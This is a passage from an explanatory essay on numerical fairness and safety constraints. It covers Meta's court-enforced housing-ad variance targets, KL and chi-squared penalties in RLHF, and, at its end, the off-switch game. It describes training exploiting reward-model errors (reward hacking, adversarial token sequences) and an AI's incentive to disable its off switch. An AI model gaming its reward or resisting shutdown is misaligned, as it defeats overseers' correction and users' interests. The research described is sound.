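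The failures of Reject Option and Bias Mitigation were easier to avoid. As implemented, both methods treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 92 percent of them, compared with 76 percent of domestic students. The corrections raised the international figure further. When the researchers set Reject Option to favour the group with the lower predicted success instead, the gap narrowed from 16 points to 9, but the method missed more struggling domestic students. Bias Mitigation changed nothing when set the same way. The researchers' own implementations partly caused these failures, but a college that saw only the adjusted scores would have struggled to notice them.

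The "unknown gender" category combined non-binary students with those whose gender the college had not recorded. The test set contained 42 of them, of whom 18 succeeded. The uncorrected model recognised 12 of the 18 (67 percent). Reject Option raised this to 13 (72 percent) but missed three more struggling students.

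## Meta's housing advertisements: a numerical fairness target enforced by a court

Meta, which owns Facebook, accepted a fairness constraint on its housing advertisements in a court settlement, so it could not abandon the constraint as Amsterdam could when its pilot went badly. The published compliance reports show Meta meeting the constraint in real use, but what people looking for a home gained from it is disputed.

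In June 2022, the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act. The Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, lists seven protected characteristics in the complaint, including race, sex, disability and religion. The complaint covered both targeting, in which an advertiser chooses an audience, and delivery, in which Meta's software decides who in that audience sees the ad. The Justice Department alleged that Meta used information about race and sex to predict how relevant an ad would be to each user. The people who saw a housing ad could therefore differ from the audience the advertiser had chosen. ProPublica had interviewed advertisers who were surprised to learn that they could not reach a diverse audience even when they tried.

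Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, then the maximum civil penalty, and to stop using a tool that found users who resembled other users. It also agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, which would bring the audience that saw a housing ad closer to the audience eligible to see it. The court approved the settlement on June 27, 2022.

### How the system changes who sees an ad

When Meta has space to show someone an ad, it holds an automatic auction among the ads that target that person. The ad with the highest total value wins, according to Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, where

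total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta bids for them.

Suppose a landlord's ad has a bid of $2 and a quality score of zero. Meta predicts that a man has a 3 percent chance of clicking on it and a woman has a 2 percent chance, so the ad is worth 0.06 for him and 0.04 for her. If the best competing ad is worth 0.05 for both, he sees the landlord's ad and she does not.

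The Variance Reduction System multiplies the bid by a number that depends on which groups have seen too little or too much of the ad so far. A multiplier of 1.3 for the woman raises the value for her to 0.052, so she sees the ad too. Alternatively, a multiplier of 0.8 for the man lowers the value for him to 0.048, so neither sees it. Either change removes the disparity. A machine learning model chooses whether to raise or lower the bid, using only a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the disparity. It does not receive the user's race or sex.

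### What "variance" measures

The settlement's "variance" is not the variance of statistics textbooks. It compares two sets of shares. A group's delivery ratio is its share of the ad's impressions, where each showing of the ad to a person counts as one impression. Its eligible ratio is its share of the eligible audience, meaning users who fit the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad on Meta in the previous 30 days. Then

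variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|.

If the eligible audience is half men and half women, and 40 percent of impressions go to men, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10 percent. This is the share of impressions Meta would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience.

Meta calculates variance separately for sex, which users report themselves, and for race, which it estimates from surnames and postcodes. The racial groups are African American, Hispanic, white and other. The limits apply to the total variance, not to each group, so a small group can lose much of its share of an ad's audience. Suppose the eligible ratio is 10 percent for Black users and 60 percent for white users. If no Black users see the ad and the white share rises to 70 percent, with the other shares unchanged, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10 percent, which satisfies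 the looser of the settlement's two limits.

Calculating variance separately for race and sex can also hide disparities between combinations of the two, as Ebadolahi (2025) points out in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*. If Black men, Black women, white men and white women each make up a quarter of the eligible audience, an ad shown equally often to Black men and white women, and to nobody else, has zero variance on both measures.

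The baseline is also open to question. The eligible ratio gives more weight to users who see more ads, but descriptions differ on which ads are counted. Imana and colleagues refer to all ads on Meta, while Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the first report by the settlement's outside reviewer, refers only to housing ads. If Guidehouse is right, past disparities in housing ad delivery affect the target. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are eligible, but over the past month each man saw six housing ads and each woman saw four. The eligible ratio is then 60 to 40, and a new ad with 60 percent of its impressions going to men has zero variance. Ebadolahi recommends defining the goal independently of past delivery.

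### The targets and the reviewer

In January 2023, the Justice Department (2023) sent the court a letter on behalf of both sides with the targets they had agreed. Each target is a level of coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance stays within a limit. The targets rose in three stages during 2023 and then stayed the same for the rest of the settlement. These are the figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, together with the results that Meta reported for the first period and for May to August 2024:

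| Variance limit | Target, April 2023 | Reported, Jan.–April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Reported, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

A parallel set of slightly lower targets covered all ads with at least 300 impressions, and Meta exceeded those in both periods as well.

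Guidehouse, a consultancy, checked the reports in two steps. Meta proposed and pays the firm, and the government accepted it. Guidehouse first made up about 10,000 people with realistic surnames and postcodes, and compared its own calculations on them with Meta's. It then recalculated variance and coverage from the totals Meta supplied for each real ad, and its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly. This is good evidence that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but Guidehouse ran no ads of its own and, as Imana and colleagues note, had little means of checking the impression counts.

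Guidehouse's tests also show how much the result depends on how race is estimated. Meta's method assigns someone to a racial group if the estimated probability is above 50 percent. When Guidehouse raised this threshold to 60 percent for its invented population, the share of ads within the 10 percent limit fell from 96 to about 60 percent, and the share within the 5 percent limit fell from 54 to 13 percent. Guidehouse considered 50 percent reasonable because it is standard practice in the financial industry. The results for invented ads are weak evidence of the true coverage of real ones, but what a target of 81 percent requires clearly depends on the threshold.

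Meta also adds random noise to the racial totals to protect privacy. In the invented data the noise usually raised the measured variance, which makes the targets harder to meet. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) identified conditions in which noise could instead raise coverage, but concluded that Meta had still complied.

### A test with real ads

Coverage does not measure how many ads would have met the limits without the system. To find out, Imana and colleagues bought six ads twice each, once with the system on and once with it off. They switched it on by declaring the ad as a housing ad. Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for other things. They expected an ad for a hair product to go mostly to Black women and one for golf to go mostly to white men. The other four promoted two universities, insurance and a financial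 product.

The researchers built each audience from North Carolina's voter records, with 7,500 people from each combination of Black or white and male or female. Meta reports viewers' regions but not their race, so for the tests on race the researchers took Black voters from some regions and white voters from others. Each ad ran for a day on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions. The researchers tested six ads three times for each of two characteristics, which made 36 pairs. The two copies in a pair went to different audiences so that they would not bid against each other. As a result, competition from other advertisers may have differed between the copies.

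The system did what the settlement required. It reduced variance by race from above 10 percent in all 18 pairs to below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. Variance by sex needed less correction, since it was already below 5 percent for 15 of the 18 ads.

Outsiders cannot see the eligible ratio, so the researchers estimated it from the average delivery ratio of the ads with the system on. This favours the system, because ads that cluster around their own average have low variance even if that average differs from the true eligible ratio. However, Meta's figures for how many of the listed voters it had matched to accounts give the estimate some independent support. They imply an audience that was 43 percent Black and 45 percent male, and the estimates were 42 and 45 percent.

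With the system on, the number of different people who saw an ad also fell by an average of 9.8 percent, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12 percent. These are nearly the same finding, because spending $20 to reach a tenth fewer people raises the cost per person by about 11 percent. Larger or longer campaigns might lose more or less reach than these one-day ads did.

### Levelling down

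Total reach can fall without harming the group that was missing out, if that group gains while the other loses. To check whether this happened, Imana and colleagues looked more closely at the six pairs for the hair product. In four of them, both groups saw less of the ad with the system on. This is levelling down, which means making groups equal by bringing the better-off group down to the worse-off group's level, or lower, without benefiting anyone.

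Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are eligible to see an ad for flats, the eligible ratio is 50 to 50, and everyone who sees the ad sees it once.

| | Men reached | Women reached | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 400 | 200 | 16.7% |
| Levelling down | 150 | 150 | 0% |
| Same total, divided equally | 300 | 300 | 0% |

With levelling down, 250 men and 50 women no longer see the ad. A woman's chance of seeing it falls from 20 to 15 percent, although the constraint was supposed to help her. Dividing the original total equally would have raised her chance to 30 percent. Variance depends only on shares, so it is zero in both cases, and the settlement gives Meta no reason to prefer either.

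Levelling down could still help women when flats are scarce, because it equalises the numbers of men and women who see the ad. Suppose there is only one flat, everyone who sees the ad applies, and the landlord chooses at random. The chance that a woman gets the flat is one third (200 in 600) without a constraint and one half (150 in 300) after levelling down. It is also one half when 300 men and 300 women see the ad, so the smaller audience does not contribute to the gain. If the landlord has a flat for every applicant, levelling down means that 50 fewer women get one.

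### Impressions, people and ads

The settlement's choice of unit matters both within each ad and when Meta adds up the ads that comply. Within an ad, the unit is the impression. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. Men and women have equal shares of the impressions, so if the eligible ratio is 50 to 50, the variance is zero. Measured by reach, which counts each person once, men's share is 99 percent and the variance is about 49 percent. A system that counts impressions can therefore improve its score by showing an ad repeatedly to the few women it has already reached.

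Reach would not be a perfect unit either. If every man saw an ad ten times and every woman saw it once, reach would be equal, but the men would be more likely to notice the ad. For a housing ad, though, whether people see it at all probably matters more than how often they see it.

Meta counts every ad equally when it calculates coverage, whether the ad had 1,000 impressions or a million, so it could meet the targets on small ads and miss them on the largest. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes spending and audience data, as a stand-in for housing ads. These had received 1.3 billion impressions, most of them from a few large campaigns. The target of 81 percent for race lets 19 percent of ads exceed the 10 percent limit. A random 19 percent of the ads would account for about 19 percent of impressions, but the largest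 19 percent would account for 79 percent. At the 5 percent limit, where 39 percent of ads may fail, the largest 39 percent could account for 90 percent of impressions.

Nobody has shown that Meta neglected large housing ads. The Justice Department said that the system would operate on all housing ads, so Meta would have had to let it work badly on large ones rather than switch it off. In 2024, coverage was slightly higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for all ads with at least 300, whereas we would expect it to be lower if Meta had neglected all but the smallest ads. But these figures group together all ads above 1,000 impressions, so they don't show what happened to ads with a million. Guidehouse received impression counts for every ad and could have checked. Imana and colleagues recommend that the reviewer do so, and that future settlements set separate targets for small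 and large ads.

### A cheaper way to balance an audience

Imana and colleagues tested whether equality required the loss of reach seen with the Variance Reduction System. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared them with a single $20 campaign that had the system on. In 36 comparisons using the same six ads, the four campaigns together nearly always reached more Black users, more white users, more women and more men, at a lower cost per person.

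Landlords could not easily divide their advertising budgets by race themselves, because the settlement bars Meta from offering them targeting by protected characteristics and most do not know the race of their audience. Meta could divide the budget for them, using the estimates of race it already makes. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, as Imana and colleagues acknowledge, so Meta would still have to measure variance and perhaps adjust the division.

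The experiment suggests that the aim of matching an ad's actual audience to its eligible audience was sound, and that Meta's method caused much of the loss. But the settlement's wording allowed that method and gave Meta no reason to look for a better one. A revised constraint could keep the aim but count people instead of impressions, set targets by size of ad, and forbid any fall in the total number of people reached. Meta already has the data for the first two changes. The third requires an estimate of how many people an ad would have reached without the system, which can be made using paired ads.

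Even with a revised formula, the targets would not cover everyone the lawsuit was about. The complaint named seven characteristics, but the targets cover only sex and estimated race or ethnicity. A lower variance does not help disabled people or families with children whom landlords' ads never reach. Leaving these groups out is a boundary failure, whereas counting impressions is a failure of the value premise.

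### The case for the settlement

The Justice Department called the settlement historic because Meta had never before agreed to change its delivery algorithms in response to a civil rights lawsuit. Meta had no obligation to measure these disparities or let anyone check them until the constraint required it to report every four months. The definition was also public and precise enough for researchers to test it with $20 ad campaigns. If the government had followed Narayanan's advice to use fairness metrics only as diagnostics, it would have had grounds to complain about Meta's ads but no numerical target to enforce.

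The best evidence that enforcement mattered comes from job and credit ads, which the court does not oversee. Meta voluntarily extended the system to them, without binding targets. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair product ad as a housing ad, 43 to 44 percent of its impressions went to Black users, close to the estimated eligible ratio. When they declared it as a job or credit ad, the share was 55 to 60 percent, not far below the 60 to 65 percent they found without the system. The comparison rests on one ad and three audiences, but the difference is large.

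Defenders can fairly justify the settlement as a limit on disparity, on the grounds that the lawsuit was about discrimination and an ad that reaches fewer people of every group discriminates against none of them. But this defence does not show that the settlement gave anyone better access to housing, and people in any group whose exposure fell through levelling down would have been better off without the constraint.

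In January 2023, the Justice Department concluded that the system would "substantially reduce" the variances, and the tests support that conclusion. In the same announcement, Assistant Attorney General Kristen Clarke made a stronger promise, to ensure that the system "addresses and eliminates discriminatory delivery". Even perfect compliance could not have guaranteed that result, because the final targets allowed almost one in five large ads to exceed the 10 percent limit for race.

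Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. At the end of 2025, the Justice Department's summary of the case listed no review after Guidehouse's fifth, which covered the period to August 2024. The department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* had not changed since January 2025. It is unclear whether the parties extended the term or whether Meta still runs the system on housing ads. If the term ended on schedule, any limit on variance in housing ads is now up to Meta, as it is for job and credit ads.

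## Reward models and the KL penalty: a limit on how far training may move a language model

Meta's settlement limits how much an ad's audience may differ from a reference audience. Developers of language models similarly limit how much a model's answers may differ from those of an earlier version, because they do not fully trust their measure of a good answer.

That measure comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots:

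1. Developers train a model on examples of good answers. The result is the reference model.
2. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to their choices. It scores each answer so that a lead of one point means a 73 percent chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of three points a 95 percent chance.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the average score.

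The score is a proxy for quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write it as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value of an answer and *X* is the reward model's error. Some error is inevitable because the data are limited and the people who compare answers have biases, so the measurement premise never holds exactly. Developers hope that a constraint on training will limit the damage the error does.

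### The penalty and the hope behind it

The usual constraint uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probability of each answer under the new model with its probability under the reference model:

KL = sum over all answers of new probability × log(new probability / reference probability).

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero if the two models behave identically. If the reference model flatters the user in 1 percent of its answers, the new model does so in 50 percent, and nothing else changes, the divergence is 1.6 nats.

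Training then maximizes

average score − β × KL,

where the developer chooses β. In the ideal solution, each answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times *e* to the power of score/β. A small β lets high scores change the model a lot, and a large β keeps it close to the reference.

The hope is that a small divergence will do little harm. A reward model should be most reliable on the kind of text it was trained on, so a language model that keeps writing such text should get mostly accurate scores. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which Kwa and colleagues cite, true performance began to fall when the divergence grew too large, which is consistent with this reasoning.

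*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that if a reward model's error always lies in an interval of width *M*, training can change the average error by at most *M*√(KL/2). If scores and true values both lie between 0 and 1, *M* is at most 2. A divergence of 0.02 nats then changes the average error by at most 0.2. At 2 nats the bound is 2, the full width of the interval, so it rules nothing out. Even a tight bound on this change would not show that the answers had improved.

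### Rare, enormous errors

Kwa and colleagues proved that the hope can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above *t* falls more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows.

Suppose errors above *t* have probability 1/*t*². An error above 1,000,000 then occurs once in a trillion answers. Let a new model produce such answers once in a thousand, and otherwise behave like the reference model. The average score rises by at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 points. (It actually rises by about 2,000, because errors above *t* average 2*t* with this tail.) The divergence is

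0.001 × log(0.001 / 0.000000000001) + 0.999 × log(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats.

Because the penalty uses a logarithm, it can stay small even when probabilities change a lot. The new model makes these answers a billion times as likely, but the log of a billion is only about 21, and the formula multiplies that by 0.001, which gives a penalty of about 0.02.

The same gain requires less KL divergence further into the tail. Every row of this table shows a gain of at least 1,000 points. The last column gives the KL divergence required if errors above *t* instead have probability *e*^(−*t*), an exponential tail.

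| Errors above | New probability | KL with a 1/*t*² tail | KL with an exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1.5 nats | 1,000 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 nats | 1,000 nats |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00003 nats | 1,000 nats |

With the exponential tail, even the cheapest way to gain 1,000 points costs about 993 nats, and 0.02 nats buys about 0.2 points.

The general proof works the same way. For any chosen *c*, raising the total probability of outcomes that score above *t* to *c*/*t* increases the average score by at least about *c*. The KL divergence is then at most about *c*/*t* times the log of 1 over the original probability of those outcomes. For a heavy tail, that log grows more slowly than *t*, so the divergence shrinks to zero as *t* increases. A further theorem extends the result to language models. A language model builds a text one token (a word or part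 of a word) at a time, and the score depends only on the finished text, so some model can produce any such change in the probabilities of finished texts.

If true value is not heavy-tailed, a tiny KL divergence cannot raise its average by much. Some models therefore get arbitrarily high reward with negligible KL divergence while being no more useful than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

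"Catastrophic" here means that training achieves nothing, not that it causes harm, but the theorem applies equally to losses. If answers that do more than *t* units of damage have probability 1/*t*² under the reference model, a change of 0.02 nats can add 1,000 units to the average damage. A small divergence therefore limits average harm only if severe harm is rare enough under the reference model.

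The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. A learning algorithm that samples a few thousand answers is very unlikely to sample a one-in-a-trillion event, so it can't reinforce that event unless earlier training has made it more common. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, score and divergence would more likely grow together, and true value might grow too. They are more worried about a fixed cap on KL, under which they expect true value to stay near its starting level.

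### Light tails and independence

The penalty works as intended when the error is light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, if true value is also light-tailed and has no upper bound, it can rise without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty.

This follows from the ideal solution, which multiplies an answer's probability by *e*^(*U*/β), or *e*^(*V*/β) × *e*^(*X*/β). If *V* and *X* are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of *V*, so true value rises exactly as it would with a perfect reward model and the same β. Suppose *V* and *X* both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and β is 0.5. True value and error then each rise by 2 points, and the divergence is 4 nats. A perfect reward model would have produced the same rise in true value with a divergence of 2 nats, so the error doubles the divergence without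 making the answers worse.

*Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) also assumes light-tailed rewards, with tails no heavier than a bell curve's. It shows that the average reward can rise by at most √2 × σ × √KL, where σ measures the spread of the rewards. With σ = 1, raising the average reward by 1,000 points would require a KL divergence of at least 500,000 nats.

Independence is harder to justify than light tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which optimization fails even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. True value follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores answers without error unless their true value is within one standard deviation of the average. For these middling answers, the error has a standard deviation of 2. A score above 6 is then about a million times as likely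 to come from a middling answer with a large error as from an excellent answer. As a developer raises the minimum score for keeping an answer, the average true value of the kept answers eventually falls back toward zero, the average for all answers.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied two kinds of dependence between true value and error. In the first, the two have a joint normal distribution, and true value varies more than the error does. Selecting for high scores then always raises average true value, whatever the correlation between the two. If the error varies more, selection can lower it. For example, if true value has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, each extra point of score comes with an average loss of a quarter point of true value. However, such a score is negatively correlated with true value from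 the start, so a developer could discover the problem before training.

In their second case, the error is heavy-tailed and large errors tend to occur on low-value answers. Selecting for high scores then pushes true value down to its minimum, whereas Kwa and colleagues found that it returns to average when errors are independent. The decline is also faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the weight of the tail alone does not determine how bad the outcome is.

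### Small average error, large regret

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on held-out comparisons. In 2025, Fluri and colleagues proved that low error in a learned reward does not bound regret, which is the difference in true value between the best available policy and the one that training produces. (A policy is a rule for choosing answers, such as a language model.)

A reward model can have a small average error and still lead to large regret, as an invented example shows. The reference model writes a certain kind of nonsense once in a million answers. The nonsense has a true value of 0, but the reward model gives it 10. All other answers have true values between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The average error is 10/1,000,000, or 0.00001, and a test on 10,000 answers would probably find no error. Without a KL penalty, training produces a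 model that writes only the nonsense, so the regret is 1, the largest possible.

A KL penalty helps only if β is large enough. A model that writes only the nonsense has a KL divergence of log(1,000,000), about 13.8 nats, from the original model. With β = 1, the penalty of 13.8 exceeds the reward of 10, and at most about 2 percent of the ideal solution's answers are nonsense. With β = 0.5, the penalty is only 6.9, and at least 98 percent are nonsense. The developer cannot tell from the average error which value of β is safe.

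*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the damage using the reward model's error on its training data and an amplification factor that grows as the language model moves away from those data. In the example, the error is tiny, but the amplification factor can be huge. The modelling premise fails as it did for Smart Check in Amsterdam, except that here the training process itself changes the population. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore evaluates a reward model by the true value of the policy it leads to, instead of by its prediction error on the reference model's answers.

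One response is to update the reward model during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) periodically retrains it on the original comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current language model is more likely to write. This improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. But reweighting cannot correct an error on a kind of answer that is missing from the comparisons, as the one-in-a-million nonsense probably would be.

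Another response is to assume a limit on the worst error instead of the average. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves high-probability guarantees for KL-penalized learning with an imperfect reward model. In the simplest version, true rewards lie between 0 and 1, noise in the observed rewards is light-tailed, and the best model the learner could fit errs by at most a fixed amount on every prompt and answer. The main results also assume that the developer knows this amount in advance, but no finite test set can establish it. In the nonsense example, the average error is 0.00001 but the worst error is 10.

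### A penalty that grows faster

The KL penalty is vulnerable because it uses the logarithm of the probability ratio. The chi-squared divergence (χ²) uses the ratio itself:

χ² = average, over the new model's answers, of (new probability / reference probability) − 1.

In the earlier example with a 1/*t*² tail, the new model gives the rare answers one time in a thousand, a billion times as often as the original model does. The chi-squared divergence is therefore about 0.001 × 1,000,000,000, or one million, while the KL divergence is 0.02.

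Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee for a penalty based on the square root of this quantity. Let *r* be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward on the reference model's behaviour, and measure gains in standard deviations of each reward under that model. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)) / *r*.

If *r* is 0.8 and both the proxy gain and χ² are 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. With the same *r* and proxy gain but a χ² of 4, the bound is −0.25, so the model may be worse than the one the developer started with.

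The guarantee holds only if the correlation is positive and the new policy never does anything that the reference policy could not have done. To calculate the bound, the developer must also know the size of the correlation, which requires some measure of true reward on a sample of the reference model's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that there may be no policy for which the bound is above zero, so a developer may be able to use the theorem to reject a change but not to find a better one.

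The rewards must also have finite variance. If their tail is heavy enough to make the variance infinite, the chi-squared penalty fails in the same way as the KL penalty. For example, suppose errors above *t* have probability 1/*t*^1.5. A model can then gain at least 1,000 points by raising the probability of errors above 10^16 from 10^−24 to 10^−13, with a chi-squared divergence of only about 0.01.

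Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties in an RLHF experiment, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward. The reference model scored 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced the score to 9.16, while the KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the chi-squared penalty to 16.94, so having a penalty mattered far more than which one was used. These results use the best strength for each penalty, which a developer would find harder to identify without access to the true reward.

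What the penalty compares can matter more than which divergence it uses. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin every time could stay close to the reference in each decision, but the patient's glucose would drift far outside the healthy range. Training with a KL penalty on individual decisions gave a true reward of about −73,400, slightly worse than the reference policy's −72,600. A KL penalty on the situations and actions that the policy led to gave −48,900, and the chi-squared version gave −47,600. The two kinds of comparison are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, but not for an agent that uses tools over many steps.

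### Evidence from real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a chatbot with Starling alone. The Pythia-based model's scores and Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts each roughly followed a bell curve. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

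They also searched for texts scored too highly by the Starling reward model. A chatbot that used the highest-scoring text they found in 1 percent of its answers would raise its average reward by only 0.026 points, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model. This is the opposite of catastrophic Goodhart, in which a huge gain in reward requires almost no divergence.

These tests measure the total score because nobody can observe the error separately. A light-tailed score does, however, suggest a light-tailed error. The tests also cannot rule out extremely rare exceptions. Sampling 16,000 texts will not reveal a one-in-a-trillion event, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

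But light tails alone do not put these models in the safe case. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, more optimization reduced true performance, which would not have happened if the models' errors were also independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true value. Answers that earn a high score by mistake may also tend to be bad.

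Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To isolate the effect of the tail, they raised a reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the sign. This leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but exaggerates the extremes. At the 8th power, for example, scores of 1 and 3 become 1 and 6,561. With a KL penalty, the scores that a stronger reward model gave the answers first rose during training and then collapsed. With a Rényi penalty, a family that includes a version of chi-squared, they mostly rose and then levelled off.

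In another experiment, weaknesses in the reward model produced the heavy tail. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to find sequences of tokens that a recent 8-billion-parameter reward model overrated. With a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a bell curve, and scores from a separate reward model eventually fell. Rényi penalties reduced both effects. The attack was artificial because the reward model received only the answer, not the prompt. Still, it shows that a test on ordinary text can miss a tail that optimization later exposes.

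The theorem for the Rényi penalty limits how far the proxy score can rise, but it doesn't show that true value rises too. It covers some tails heavier than an exponential, but not the 1/*t*² tail of the earlier example.

The evidence therefore does not support assuming that the errors are light-tailed and independent. The tails seem light on ordinary text, but the errors are probably not independent, and strong optimization can expose heavy tails. Published tests of tails cover only a few open models, so they provide little evidence about the reward models leading companies use internally.

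Developers can guarantee that one assumption holds by capping the score. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, and that researchers routinely cap rewards when training agents on Atari games. In the nonsense example, a cap of 1 would remove most of the incentive to produce nonsense. But capping can also distort the goal. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for a huge loss as for an even larger one.

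### Constraints on averages

The KL penalty does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. *Safe RLHF* (2023) adds a constraint aimed at harm itself. It trains one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harmfulness. It then maximizes average helpfulness subject to

average cost ≤ *d*,

where *d* is a limit set by the developer. The algorithm enforces this with a second penalty, whose weight it adjusts during training.

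In a common version, a cost above zero means that an answer is unsafe, and *d* is zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can then pass while giving unsafe answers. If its answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5 and the model passes, although the second answer is unsafe. The paper calls this "safety compensation" because very safe answers offset unsafe ones.

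The same arithmetic permits rare but severe harm. Suppose 999 answers in 1,000 have a cost of −1 and the other has a cost of 900. The average is −0.999 + 0.9, or about −0.1, so the model passes even though one answer in 1,000 is severely harmful. The KL penalty would hardly discourage this. If the reference model gave such answers once in a million, making them a thousand times as common would add only about 0.006 nats to the KL divergence.

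Developers use averages because it is hard to train a model under the stricter rule described in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), which would keep the harm score of every possible answer below zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) proposes making the average more trustworthy by training against a pessimistic version of the limit and then testing the finished model. This addresses uncertainty about the average, but a model whose average is known to be low can still cause severe harm in rare cases.

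A limit on average cost restricts rare harm more tightly if safe answers cannot have negative costs. If the average is then at most 0.1, at most one in 9,000 answers (0.1/900) can have a cost of 900. Peng and colleagues' method similarly counts only the amount by which each answer exceeds the limit, so safe answers count as zero and cannot offset unsafe ones. They tested it on a model that already met the average constraint although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make that model safer, but their method reduced the number of unsafe answers.

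Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, consider the whole distribution of costs and aim for a new model that is no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given level of cost. According to the cost model, 55 percent of the reference model's answers were safe, compared with 93 percent after Safe RLHF, which constrains the average cost, and between 88 and 97 percent for versions of the new method. Constraining the average had therefore already made the answers much safer by this measure. On a separate set of adversarial prompts, one version that gave extra weight to the costliest answers beat Safe RLHF in 28 percent of comparisons, lost in 20 percent and tied in the rest.

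Chittepu and colleagues train with a constraint that is weaker than their aim. It adds up the improvements across the cost distribution and requires the total to be large enough, without subtracting any deterioration. A model could satisfy it by making most answers much safer and the worst ones worse. The proof rules this out only if no part of the distribution gets worse, which they say is typically close to true by the end of training.

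## The off-switch game: a proof that an uncertain machine will let itself be switched off

Developers who cannot rule out rare but severe harm may at least want to be able to switch a system off. A system that pursues a goal may have a reason to prevent this, because it usually cannot reach the goal once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In 2015, Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigible" for an agent that lets people correct it or switch it off.

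*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that a machine can have a reason of its own not to disable its off switch if it is trying to do what a person wants, is unsure what that is, and is dealing with a rational person. Russell, a co-author, regards the result as an important step towards "provably beneficial AI", according to *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025).

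### Why waiting pays

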